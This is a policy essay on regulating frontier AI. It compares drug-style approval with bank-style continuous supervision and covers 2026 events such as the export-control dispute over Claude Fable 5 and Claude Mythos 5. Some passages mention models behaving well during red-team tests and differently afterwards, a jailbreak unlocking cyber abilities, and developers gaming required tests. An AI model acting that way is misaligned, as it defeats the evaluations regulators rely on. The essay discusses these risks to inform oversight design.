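The veto gives companies a reason to take the tests seriously. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need for its own decision, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell add that the trials cost companies far more than the final review does. A drug company also makes much of its profit from its newest products, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. That incentive might be stronger for an AI developer that wants to release a new model every six months.

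A regulator has less leverage after it grants approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The manufacturers had made 85 commitments to do further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. An AI regulator would be wise to get the evidence it needs before approval, or to let the approval expire if the developer doesn't provide any evidence still outstanding.

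### Where frontier AI fits badly

A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, so doctors' reports about thousands of patients add up to evidence about one product. Reports about an AI model are harder to combine because customers adapt and use it differently. One may fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on its own data, while another connects it to software that lets it act on the internet. If the first customer reports an accident, the authority has to work out whether the second faces the same danger. This problem would remain even if the law clearly defined what counts as a new model.

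Drug regulators also know much of what can go wrong. They can look for liver damage, measure it and estimate how often it will occur. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish Knightian uncertainty, in which an authority can list the possible harms but cannot attach probabilities to them, from radical uncertainty, in which it cannot complete the list. They point out that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, even though everyone knew that prices could fall.

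Drug regulators can learn a lot from large samples. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. (The standard rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patients.) This works because future patients will resemble those in the trial. Three thousand harmless answers from an AI model are much less reassuring. A model that failed once in 1,000 questions would fail a million times in a billion. Attackers also keep trying questions until they find one that works, so their questions aren't a random sample.

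Harm from AI can also reach people who never chose to use it. If France approves a drug that the FDA refuses, most Americans will never take it. But an attacker could use a model approved in France, or one that no authority has examined, against an American hospital. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider international agreement on minimum requirements much more important for AI than for medicine.

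Medicine has safeguards besides the FDA. Doctors decide who should take a drug, and insurers usually pay only for approved treatments, which makes an illegal market harder to sustain. Clinical trials are also hard to hide, because they involve hospitals, outside scientists and public registers. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. A company that builds a product on the model may change the model's safeguards, even though it knows much less about the model than the developer does.

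### What could carry over

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. They think some of the missing conditions for it could develop, and a few others already exist. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a data center operator might notice a large run the developer had not reported. The small number of leading companies also makes inspection easier, although cheaper training methods could change that.

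Better tests would also help. Researchers now rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Because a model may learn to behave well during such tests and differently afterwards, Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding trials in realistic but isolated settings and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. These methods could reveal different faults, but if they all depended on the developer's own records, one missing record could undermine the whole review.

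An AI authority could also borrow the surrogate endpoint from drug regulation. The FDA sometimes accepts evidence that a cancer drug shrinks tumors, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Similarly, an AI authority could test whether a model helps with individual steps in making a biological weapon. The comparison is only partial, because researchers can later check whether shrinking tumors did prolong lives, but they have no record of AI-assisted pandemics with which to check the AI test.

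Drug approval developed over decades. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government act against bad drugs only once they were on sale. Congress added review before sale in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could use reporting duties and other light rules to learn what they need to know before taking on a veto. They acknowledge that, with this approach, the first disaster could be very hard to recover from.

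Drug regulation also offers some evidence against the fear that countries with strict approval will have to lower their standards to compete. European drug regulators long required less than the FDA did, but Europe gradually moved toward the American model, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. This evidence is limited because a company that wants to sell drugs to Americans has to satisfy the FDA wherever its laboratories are, while an AI developer that publishes its weights abroad may not need American permission to reach American users.

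### How often a good test is wrong

An authority will make mistakes even when the product is clearly defined and developers are honest. Suppose it reviews 1,000 models, 2 percent of them dangerous, and its test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 5 percent of the safe ones.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
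| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

About three quarters of the refusals (49 out of 65) are mistaken, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. The authority still stops four in five dangerous models. Only 4 of the 935 approved models are dangerous, or about 0.4 percent, compared with 2 percent if it had approved everything.

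Whether this is a good bargain depends on what each mistake costs. Let *H* be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, *D* the benefit society loses when the authority refuses a safe one, and *w* the cost of making any model wait for its review. Ignoring the cost of the tests, approval does better than releasing everything if

16*H* > 49*D* + 1,000*w*

Suppose *D* is $500 million and *w* is $50 million. Mistaken refusals then cost $24.5 billion and waiting costs $50 billion, so approval is worthwhile only if *H* exceeds about $4.7 billion. Halving the wait would save slightly more than eliminating every mistaken refusal.

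A dangerous model won't necessarily cause a disaster. If it has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, *H* is $10 billion and approval saves $85.5 billion more than it costs. If the chance is 0.1 percent, *H* is $1 billion and approval costs $58.5 billion more than it saves. Nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, so a legislature can use this calculation to identify which assumptions to argue about, but not to determine whether approval is worthwhile.

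The authority could use a stricter test, say one that catches 95 percent of dangerous models but fails 20 percent of safe ones. It would stop three more dangerous models but mistakenly refuse 147 more safe ones, so it is an improvement only if *H* is more than 49 times *D*, or $24.5 billion here. If *H* is $10 billion, the more lenient test is better. A developer's plan to publish a model's weights could justify the stricter test, because withdrawing the model later would do little to limit the harm.

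These figures assume that each developer gets one attempt. If a developer could submit the same dangerous model three times, with an independent 20 percent chance of passing each time, the chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A developer could get a similar advantage by testing privately and submitting only the best result. The authority therefore needs to see every relevant test, including failures, and to require a real change to a model before considering it again.

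A real authority would also have trouble measuring its own accuracy. If eight developers each submitted three models a year, the same error rates would produce slightly more than one mistaken refusal a year and one dangerous approval about every ten years. Officials would hear regularly from developers who thought a refusal was wrong, but they might spend their whole careers without seeing enough cases to tell whether the test caught 80 percent of dangerous models or 40 percent.

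### Between one review and the next

All these calculations assume that a developer finishes a model, submits it and then leaves it unchanged. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on January 1 and lets its engineers use it immediately. The authority approves the model on July 1, and the developer releases it that day. On September 1 the developer trains it further and connects it to new tools, and the following July it replaces the model. The model has been in use for 18 months, but people were using an approved version for only two of them.

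Risk can arise at any point in those 18 months. A drug that fails its trials usually stays on a shelf, where few people have reason to steal it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unreleased AI model is different, because a thief who copies the weights can use the model straight away. The company's staff might also give the model access to important systems before anyone outside has examined it. After release, a new tool may let a model carry out an attack that it could previously only describe.

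One reply is to begin the reviews earlier. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) identifies three points at which the government could require permission: setting up a large computing cluster, training a model, and deploying it. Microsoft, for instance, might need a license for the data center where OpenAI trains a model, and OpenAI would need one license to train the model and another to release it. Officials could check the data center's defenses against model theft before training began. They could also require regular tests during training and monitoring after release.

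More reviews also mean more chances to refuse a safe model. Suppose the authority tests each model twice, once during training and once before release, with the same error rates as before and independent results. It would stop about 19 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 16, but it would also refuse 96 safe ones instead of 49. If *H* is $10 billion, testing twice is still an improvement, provided that training continues during the first review. If every developer had to stop training and wait another month, the delay would outweigh the benefit. Both tests may also miss the same dangerous models, in which case the second would catch fewer than this calculation suggests.

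The SAFE AI Act, which existed only as an outline in November, now has a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The law would still need to define when internal deployment begins, because a researcher who runs a few experiments on a half-trained model is not taking the same risk as a company that lets the model write and run code on its main servers.

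Approval systems usually require a new review when a product changes enough after release. A drug company, for example, needs FDA approval before selling a drug made with a major manufacturing change, must notify the FDA of a moderate change, and can describe minor ones in an annual report. Congress has also let the FDA approve some planned changes to medical devices in advance, which is useful for software that its maker expects to retrain. An AI authority could also approve routine updates in advance, as long as the developer stayed within agreed limits and kept testing.

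The authority should compare the current model with the last version it reviewed, because many small updates can add up to a large change even if each one looks minor next to the version before it. Attackers may also find a new way to misuse a model that the developer hasn't changed. Rules about changes can't catch this, but a review at a fixed renewal date would.

### Voluntary reviews and a forced withdrawal

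The US government tried both voluntary review and compulsion in June 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

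Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Those partners may get it before the public does, so officials could have more than 30 days before general release. But the order does not let officials block the release, and its test is based only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen.

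Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, before the framework was due. The two products share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense. On June 12 the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

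The two sides described the danger differently. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a method that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the method had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

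The administration stopped a dangerous model if it was right, but if Anthropic was right, the refusal was a mistake, because attackers could get most of what Fable offered from other sources. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its account. It also complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Without a written finding, outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

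Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

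The restriction lasted 18 days, which is short compared with a drug review, and that speed is the best argument for an emergency power. But developers had no published standard to meet, and the government could have kept the models off the market much longer. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack become possible, how easily someone could turn the method into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use such a scale to explain its decisions, but the companies it regulates should not have the final say over the scoring.

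### Congress and the September accord

Opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have required developers to give the government access to models 45 days before release. Developers can decline to take part under the executive order, and compulsory access would prevent that. But access alone would not amount to approval, because officials would also need the authority to stop a release if they found a serious danger.

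In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed giving the government authority to block model releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have applied this authority to certain unsafe models and let developers challenge a decision in federal court. The draft would also have required developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

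The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. By September 29 the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the November election. The disagreement over testing mattered because a power to block unsafe models is of little use to an agency that has to rely on the developer to tell it which ones are unsafe.

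At the end of that month the White House chose the voluntary Joint Commitment instead, and its first deadlines are close. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies are to hire external auditors by December 31 and have January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor may find that a company has broken its promises, but the commitment creates no approval authority that could keep the company's model off the market.

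By December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that went further than the accord. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and independent organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues warn that most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The revised FRONTIER Act also includes the power to issue emergency orders.

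### Who should bear the doubt

Libertarian groups opposed the idea of an FDA for AI soon after people proposed it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long argued that licensing protects established companies from competition. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, objects to restricting AI over harms that remain hypothetical. Other critics would rely instead on lawsuits, existing law and the companies themselves.

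The worry about competition is well founded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and Microsoft also supported licensing. Smith, who supports licensing, accepts that badly designed rules could entrench a few powerful companies. A $20 million application would take up 2 percent of a $1 billion development budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Exempting small developers would remove much of that burden, but they can also build dangerous models.

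Supporters answer that lawsuits come too late. Smith argues that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that the government should act before they occur. The psychologist Gary Marcus urged Congress in 2023 to create an FDA-like regime for large-scale deployment. Even after the dispute over Fable, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases.

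The two sides disagree most about what should happen when the evidence is unclear. Under an approval regime, doubt counts against the developer, who could otherwise release a model unless somebody showed that it was too dangerous. This is reasonable when a mistake would be very hard to reverse and a test can reduce the doubt. If the test is no better than chance, requiring it only adds delay and false reassurance. A test that failed 5 percent of all models at random would stop one of the 20 dangerous models in the earlier example and, as before, 49 safe ones.

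This favors a narrow approval requirement over a general one. An authority can learn a good deal by letting a model try to break into a practice computer network, but much less by asking whether the model would obey its developer in a situation nobody has imagined. Where testing is weak, a license can help because it can require secure data centers and limits on internal use without anyone having to predict everything a model might do.

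An approval law must also specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could generally sell its drug after 60 days unless the FDA had objected. Since 1962 it has had to wait for FDA approval. The older rule would protect AI developers from an understaffed or hostile agency, but a dangerous model could reach the public before the agency had finished reviewing it. The newer rule gives the agency more time but also lets it block a company by doing nothing. A legislature that chooses the newer rule should therefore let developers ask a court to order a decision, and fund enough expert staff to make decisions on time.

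## Continuous supervision: what bank regulators added and what it achieved

Even when an approval authority meets every deadline, it judges a model at a single point in time. Bank supervisors, by contrast, receive figures from a large bank throughout the year, talk regularly with its managers, and can press it to change practices that break no rule.

The federal government has examined American banks since the 1860s, long before it had many rules to enforce. Its first binding minimum for bank capital dates from 1985. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, asks in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) what supervisors are for now that the rules fill half a dozen volumes. He starts from the fact that nobody can directly measure the chance that a bank will fail. Regulators therefore limit things they can measure, such as capital, but a bank can stay within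 those limits while its risk rises. Supervisors are there to notice when that happens.

For example, since the 2008 crisis banks have had to hold capital against every credit line they commit to. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are formally uncommitted while quietly assuring customers that they will honor them. Banks do not report these lines, so a regulator will learn of them only from someone with access to the bank. Similarly, an AI developer might pass a required hacking test because it had trained the model on very similar questions. Officials could not detect this from the score alone, but they might if they could read the training records.

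### From a daily report to a formal order

Large banks send supervisors figures, some of them daily, on their cash, borrowing and trading. Supervisors also hold regular meetings at several levels of the bank. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The senior supervisor deals with the supervised bank's chief executive and board, financial analysts deal with its chief financial officer, and other specialists deal with the heads of its businesses.

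An examination goes deeper into one subject. Examiners question auditors and risk managers, and check transactions to see whether the bank followed its own policies (Hirtle and Kovner, *Bank Supervision*, 2020).

Supervisors usually rate each bank once a year. The main American scale, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1 (best) to 5, then use their judgment to set an overall score instead of taking the average. The ratings are confidential, but a bank with a poor one pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its directors or senior managers.

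When supervisors find a problem, they often begin by sending the bank a confidential notice called a "matter requiring attention", or "requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The notice carries no penalty. If the bank does not fix the problem, supervisors can lower its rating, issue a public order, restrict its growth or fine it. They can also hold up a merger, and Tarullo observes that banks become much more diligent when they have one pending.

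Congress took a long time to provide these intermediate steps. Tarullo draws on *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025), a history of bank supervision by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta. Under the law of 1863, the Comptroller of the Currency could close a bank that broke the rules but had few milder penalties. Closing a bank over a minor violation would have deprived its town of credit, so examiners often relied on persuasion and an implied threat. Congress authorized cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and broader fines in 1978. An AI law that let officials revoke a license but impose no milder penalty would put them in much the same position as the first Comptroller.

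Most of the tools have a plausible equivalent for AI:

| Tool | At a large bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Cash, borrowing and trading | Training runs, internal uses of models and security alerts |
| Meetings | Executives, directors and risk managers | Research leaders, security staff and whoever can stop a release |
| Examinations | Checking a sample of loans against the bank's policy | Repeating a sample of the developer's safety tests |
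| Ratings | Confidential scores from 1 to 5 | Confidential scores for security, testing and internal controls |
| Required corrections | A deadline to repair a faulty risk model | A deadline to limit who can copy model weights |
| Formal orders | Fines, limits on growth or removal of an executive | Fines, a delayed release or limits on internal use |

The ratings would be the hardest part of bank supervision to copy. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital and bad loans with those of hundreds of others, whereas an AI supervisor would compare five or ten companies without an agreed measure of risk.

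### About twenty people for each bank

In 2014 the New York Fed had an average of 12 full-time staff on the team for each of its largest and most complex firms, and teams ranged from 8 to 21 people. Another 9 specialists per firm, on average, followed particular risks, such as the firm's lending or mathematical models. That makes about 21 people per firm and 241 in all, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. The figures cover some insurers as well as banks, and leave out staff at the Federal Reserve Board and other agencies that supervised the same companies.

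Before 2011, the risk specialists mostly moved from bank to bank on short projects. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed wanted more of them to understand how one firm made money and what could go wrong there. The share who spent at least two-thirds of their time on a single firm rose from under 5 percent to over 30 percent.

The firm teams used to have offices inside the banks, but better remote access to bank systems made this less necessary. AI supervisors should be more cautious about working remotely, because every new connection gives a thief another way to reach the model weights. Wills warns that supervisors could become targets for hackers. Supervisors could review most documents from their own offices but inspect the weights only at the developer's site, without taking a copy.

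### Wills's test and the argument by elimination

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that a government should use supervision only if it could achieve the aim, no other kind of regulation can, and the aim is important enough to justify the risks of official discretion. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions.

Some supporters would also make the supervision continuous and dedicated, as it is at the largest banks. Supervisors would gather information all year instead of visiting on fixed dates, and the same people would follow one developer long enough to learn whose warnings its managers tend to ignore. This is expensive, but regulators would only have to do it for a few frontier developers.

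Banking research gives some support for continuous supervision. Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez found in 1999 that the confidential information from a bank examination stayed useful for 18 months to three years. A developer that replaced its main model every six months would go through three to six models in that time.

The first of Wills's conditions is the hardest to establish, because fixed rules, market discipline and approval can each be inadequate alone and still work well together. Suppose a legislature wants to catch 80 percent of serious safety problems, and that public disclosure, an annual audit and a test before release each catch half. If they miss problems independently of one another, only one problem in eight gets past all three, so together they catch 87.5 percent.

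The three checks may well not be independent. If all three rely on documents that the developer wrote, they could miss the same problems and together catch only 50 percent. A supervisor who also catches half of all problems, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would then raise the total to 75 percent. If the three checks were independent, the same supervisor would raise it only from 87.5 to about 94 percent. Supervision is most useful if officials can see things that auditors, customers and testers cannot, such as how a developer uses a model before release or a near miss that falls outside the legal definition of an incident.

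Wills's scheme combines supervision with a legislated rule and a license, because it bans training large models without oversight. The threshold for the ban has to be right, because supervisors who heard of a dangerous project below it would have no authority to examine it, however flexible their powers over developers above it.

The third condition, that supervision could achieve the aim, needs evidence of its own. The failure of other instruments does not supply it.

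### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

*The Supervisory Approach* (Ward 2002), a Cambridge paper, criticized the plans for Basel II for relying too much on supervisors. There was then almost no evidence on whether supervision worked, even at the best-funded agencies. Ward objected that a bank's own estimate of its risk does not correct its incentive to take too much. Good supervisors also need skill, legal power and the right incentives, which are hard to provide together. Vague standards leave decisions to officials, which some legal systems cannot easily accept. Outsiders also cannot see how officials apply those standards, so countries that agreed on the same text may enforce it very differently.

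All four objections apply to AI, including the last, because American and European supervisors could read the same safety plan and reach opposite conclusions. Ward preferred to keep numerical rules and get better at revising them. That was practical for banks, which already had a capital ratio to improve, but it is much less practical for AI.

Economists have since filled part of the gap in the evidence. A 2020 study by Hirtle, Kovner and Matthew Plosser used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts get extra attention, even after allowing for their size and risk. A bank with $20 billion in assets might rank near the top in one district and far lower in New York. The economists matched top-ranked banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had safer loans, steadier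 income and smaller setbacks in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

This is good evidence that more supervision can reduce ordinary risk at little cost. But the banks being compared all had supervisors, and steadying a bank's income is very different from preventing a rare disaster. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, and Tarullo points out that most such research comes from people connected to a banking agency, because outsiders cannot get the confidential data.

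*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule the banks don't choose. If ratings rise and fall depending on whose turn it is, the examiners are the likely cause. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Bank failure rates were also higher where state supervision was more lenient.

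The economists found no sign that state examiners were protecting their careers. According to Hirtle and Kovner, the economists attributed the gap to state officials' greater concern for the local economy. Economic concerns could also influence AI regulation, because the FRONTIER Act would give important powers to an official in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The study also shows that the same bank can get different ratings on the same scale, so an AI developer's rating might depend a good deal on which official wrote it.

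Researchers have also studied what happens when supervisors move away. In 1983 the regional supervisor for savings and loan associations in Texas and neighboring states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners left. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that after the move, the associations it oversaw took more risk than similar ones elsewhere. Hirtle and Kovner describe several studies of office closures in which banks took more risk and earned less when their supervisors were farther away.

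The effect on lending is less clear. When the European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, risk fell but so did lending, at least at first. More encouragingly, surprise inspections led small Italian banks to cut lending to troubled companies and, over the following quarters, to lend more to healthy ones. In a similar study of AI, researchers would have to check whether supervisors delayed every model or mainly the dangerous ones.

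### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses but did not get the bank to fix them in time. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a Federal Reserve review published the following month.

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank managed liquidity, its ability to pay out cash |
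| May 2022 | Issued three more on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | Took no action when the bank missed a new requirement to hold enough cash and liquid assets |
| August 2022 | Lowered its management rating and began drafting an agreement to make it improve |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on its models of interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Closed the bank with other regulators, the agreement still unfinished |

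Sixteen months passed between the first of these findings and the failure, long enough for an AI developer to replace its main model twice.

The supervisors also misjudged how serious the danger was. Tarullo finds that they concentrated on the bank's process for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to its worsening liquidity. Uninsured deposits made up 94 percent of the bank's deposits, against about 45 percent for the industry. The bank reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but counting the losses on its bonds would have left it with a shortfall of about $3 billion.

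The bank's own models gave the clearest warning. When they showed too much risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its investments, and the supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. An AI developer could do the same by rewriting a test that its model had failed. A supervisor should treat that as serious unless the developer can show that the original test was wrong, using evidence it did not choose after seeing the result.

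Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. We also rarely hear about the banks that supervisors saved, because there is no public inquiry when a bank quietly fixes a problem. But Signature Bank and First Republic failed in the same spring as Silicon Valley Bank, and all three had been among the country's 30 largest banks. Tarullo concludes that the failures were not just due to bad luck or a few poor examiners.

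### Checklists, careers and good times

In Tarullo's explanation, agency leaders want to be strict but cannot watch every examiner, so they issue a list of priorities. Examiners who work through the list are safe from criticism. If they spend three weeks on an unfamiliar risk that is not on it, they may fall behind on the listed items, and their superiors may reject their findings. The bank may also hear that its examiners have lost their superiors' support and start to ignore them.

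As the list gets longer, examiners have less time for anything else. They can end up pressing a bank about minor paperwork and missing the problem that will make it fail. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, and they usually answer that a bank failure is unlikely and far off, but the consequences of annoying their superiors are immediate.

This would be especially damaging in AI, where supervisors are needed mainly because nobody can write a complete list in advance. An agency could reserve perhaps a fifth of each team's time for questions the team chooses. It could also set deadlines for senior officials to accept or reject requests for tougher action, and record who decided. The Government Accountability Office proposed a clearer process of this kind after the 2023 failures. Tarullo thinks it would help a little but would not remove the career incentives.

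Supervisors also face political pressure to be lenient in good times, because few voters want less credit during a boom. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained, and held a hearing that September. Over the next several years more than 500 banks failed, many of them with large losses on commercial property.

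AI supervisors might have more support than bank supervisors. Campaign groups, researchers and some employees of the developers already argue for caution before any disaster, and banking has few equivalents. But a developer will always know when a supervisor has been too strict and can complain to Congress, while the public may not learn that a supervisor was too lenient until something goes wrong.

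### Capture and its remedies

There is only fairly weak evidence for the common suspicion that supervisors go easy on a bank because they hope to work there. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi followed the careers of American bank regulators and found that they moved between agencies and banks, in both directions, most when enforcement was strict. That suggests banks hire former supervisors for their knowledge of the rules, not as a reward for past favors. Tarullo adds that a rigorous analyst is more useful to a bank than a lenient one.

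There are reasons to worry more about AI. A specialist who leaves the government has only a handful of frontier developers to choose from, and shares in one of them could be worth many years of public salary. Supervisors may also come to share a company's views because they spend every week with its staff, even if they have no thought of working there, and this would not show up in career records.

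Bank regulators have several defenses:

- They rotate staff. The Federal Reserve limits senior supervisors at the largest firms to five years with one firm, and those whose assignments had ended had stayed 2.3 years on average, according to Eisenbach and colleagues.
- They compare firms. A team that examines the same practice at several banks is less likely to accept one bank's view of what is normal.
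- They restrict job moves. A senior examiner must generally wait a year before working for a bank that he or she examined.
- They share the work between agencies. Hirtle and Kovner cite an international study that found fewer bad loans where a central bank shared supervision with another authority.

Each has drawbacks. If a new senior supervisor needs six months to understand an AI developer, a 2.3-year stay leaves less than two years of well-informed work. A long ban on industry jobs would discourage good applicants, who might reasonably ask for pay during the waiting period. With only five developers, a second agency would compete with the first for the same few experts. Comparing firms seems the most worthwhile, since it improves the supervisors' knowledge as well as their independence.

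### Washington cuts back

American bank supervision has become lighter since 2025. Tarullo, who strongly disapproves, describes these changes:

- In October 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent.
- The same month, two other banking agencies proposed to define an "unsafe or unsound" practice mainly as one likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances.
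- In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed even if its governance and controls are deficient, provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory.
- In April 2026 it began to require special approval for examinations that compare several banks.

The officials responsible want examiners to spend less time on procedures and documents. Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly supports their case, since the bank's supervisors did study procedures while it was running out of money. But its reported capital looked healthy until shortly before it failed, and a supervisor who must wait for the financial figures to deteriorate may have only days left to act.

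This approach would suit AI even less, because an AI supervisor has no equivalent of the capital figure that a bank examiner can still check when ignoring management. For now, most of the supervisor's work would be judging how a developer tests its models, protects them and decides whether to release them.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026 will also affect any new supervisor. The Court held that Congress could not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to reach most independent agencies, though a decision the same day seems to exempt the Federal Reserve. The president could therefore probably fire the head of a new AI agency at will. That would let a president press the agency to ease off for the sake of faster growth before an election, or to be severe with a developer the president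 disliked. Because most supervision is confidential, outsiders might not notice either kind of interference. The law should at least require written reasons for any order that delays or withdraws a model. Anthropic said it did not get detailed written reasons during the dispute over Fable.

### What banks get in return

Some scholars doubt that bank supervision can be separated from the special position of banks. Lev Menand, a law professor, argues in *Why Supervise Banks?* (2021) that banks do a public job when they create money. When a bank makes a loan, it credits the borrower's account with a deposit that the borrower can spend like cash. In his view, the government has delegated part of its monetary system to banks, and supervisors have wide discretion over banks because of that delegation. Conti-Brown and Vanatta similarly describe supervision as a long negotiation between the government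 and private banks over who bears the risks of finance.

AI developers have neither this public role nor a bank's safety net, so the analogy is weaker than the similar size and complexity of the firms might suggest. But governments also place resident officials at some companies without public backing, because their operations can endanger the public. Federal inspectors work in American slaughterhouses every day the plants operate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants.

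However, those inspectors mostly check compliance with fairly definite standards or license terms. Bank supervisors more often tell a company to be more careful than the rules require. The public danger from AI is therefore a strong argument for giving officials access to developers, but a weaker one for expecting developers to defer to unwritten advice as much as bankers do. A legislature could grant broad access at once, list the grounds on which supervisors may issue binding orders, and extend the list as supervisors learn more.

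Wills's proposed ban would replace some of the missing leverage, because a developer would need to cooperate to keep operating. In return, supervisors could oversee developers that were open with them less intrusively, and pass on good safety practices between companies. They would have to share those practices without revealing trade secrets, which is harder with five fierce competitors than with several thousand banks.

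### The price of a hundred supervisors

If the government assigned 20 people to each of five developers, at $1 million per person a year for pay, computing and secure offices, it would spend $20 million a year on each developer and $100 million a year in all.

The developers could easily afford this as a fee. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). On that measure its costs were about $20.9 billion, or roughly $20 million every two hours. A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier, with $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would pay about 0.6 percent of its yearly AI spending.

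The cost would be higher, because dedicated teams need support from lawyers, managers and researchers. The New York Fed had about 675 supervisory staff in 2014, or 2.8 for each person working on the largest firms. At the same ratio, an AI agency would have 280 people and a budget of $280 million. These estimates are probably too high, since the New York Fed's total includes people who oversaw smaller banks.

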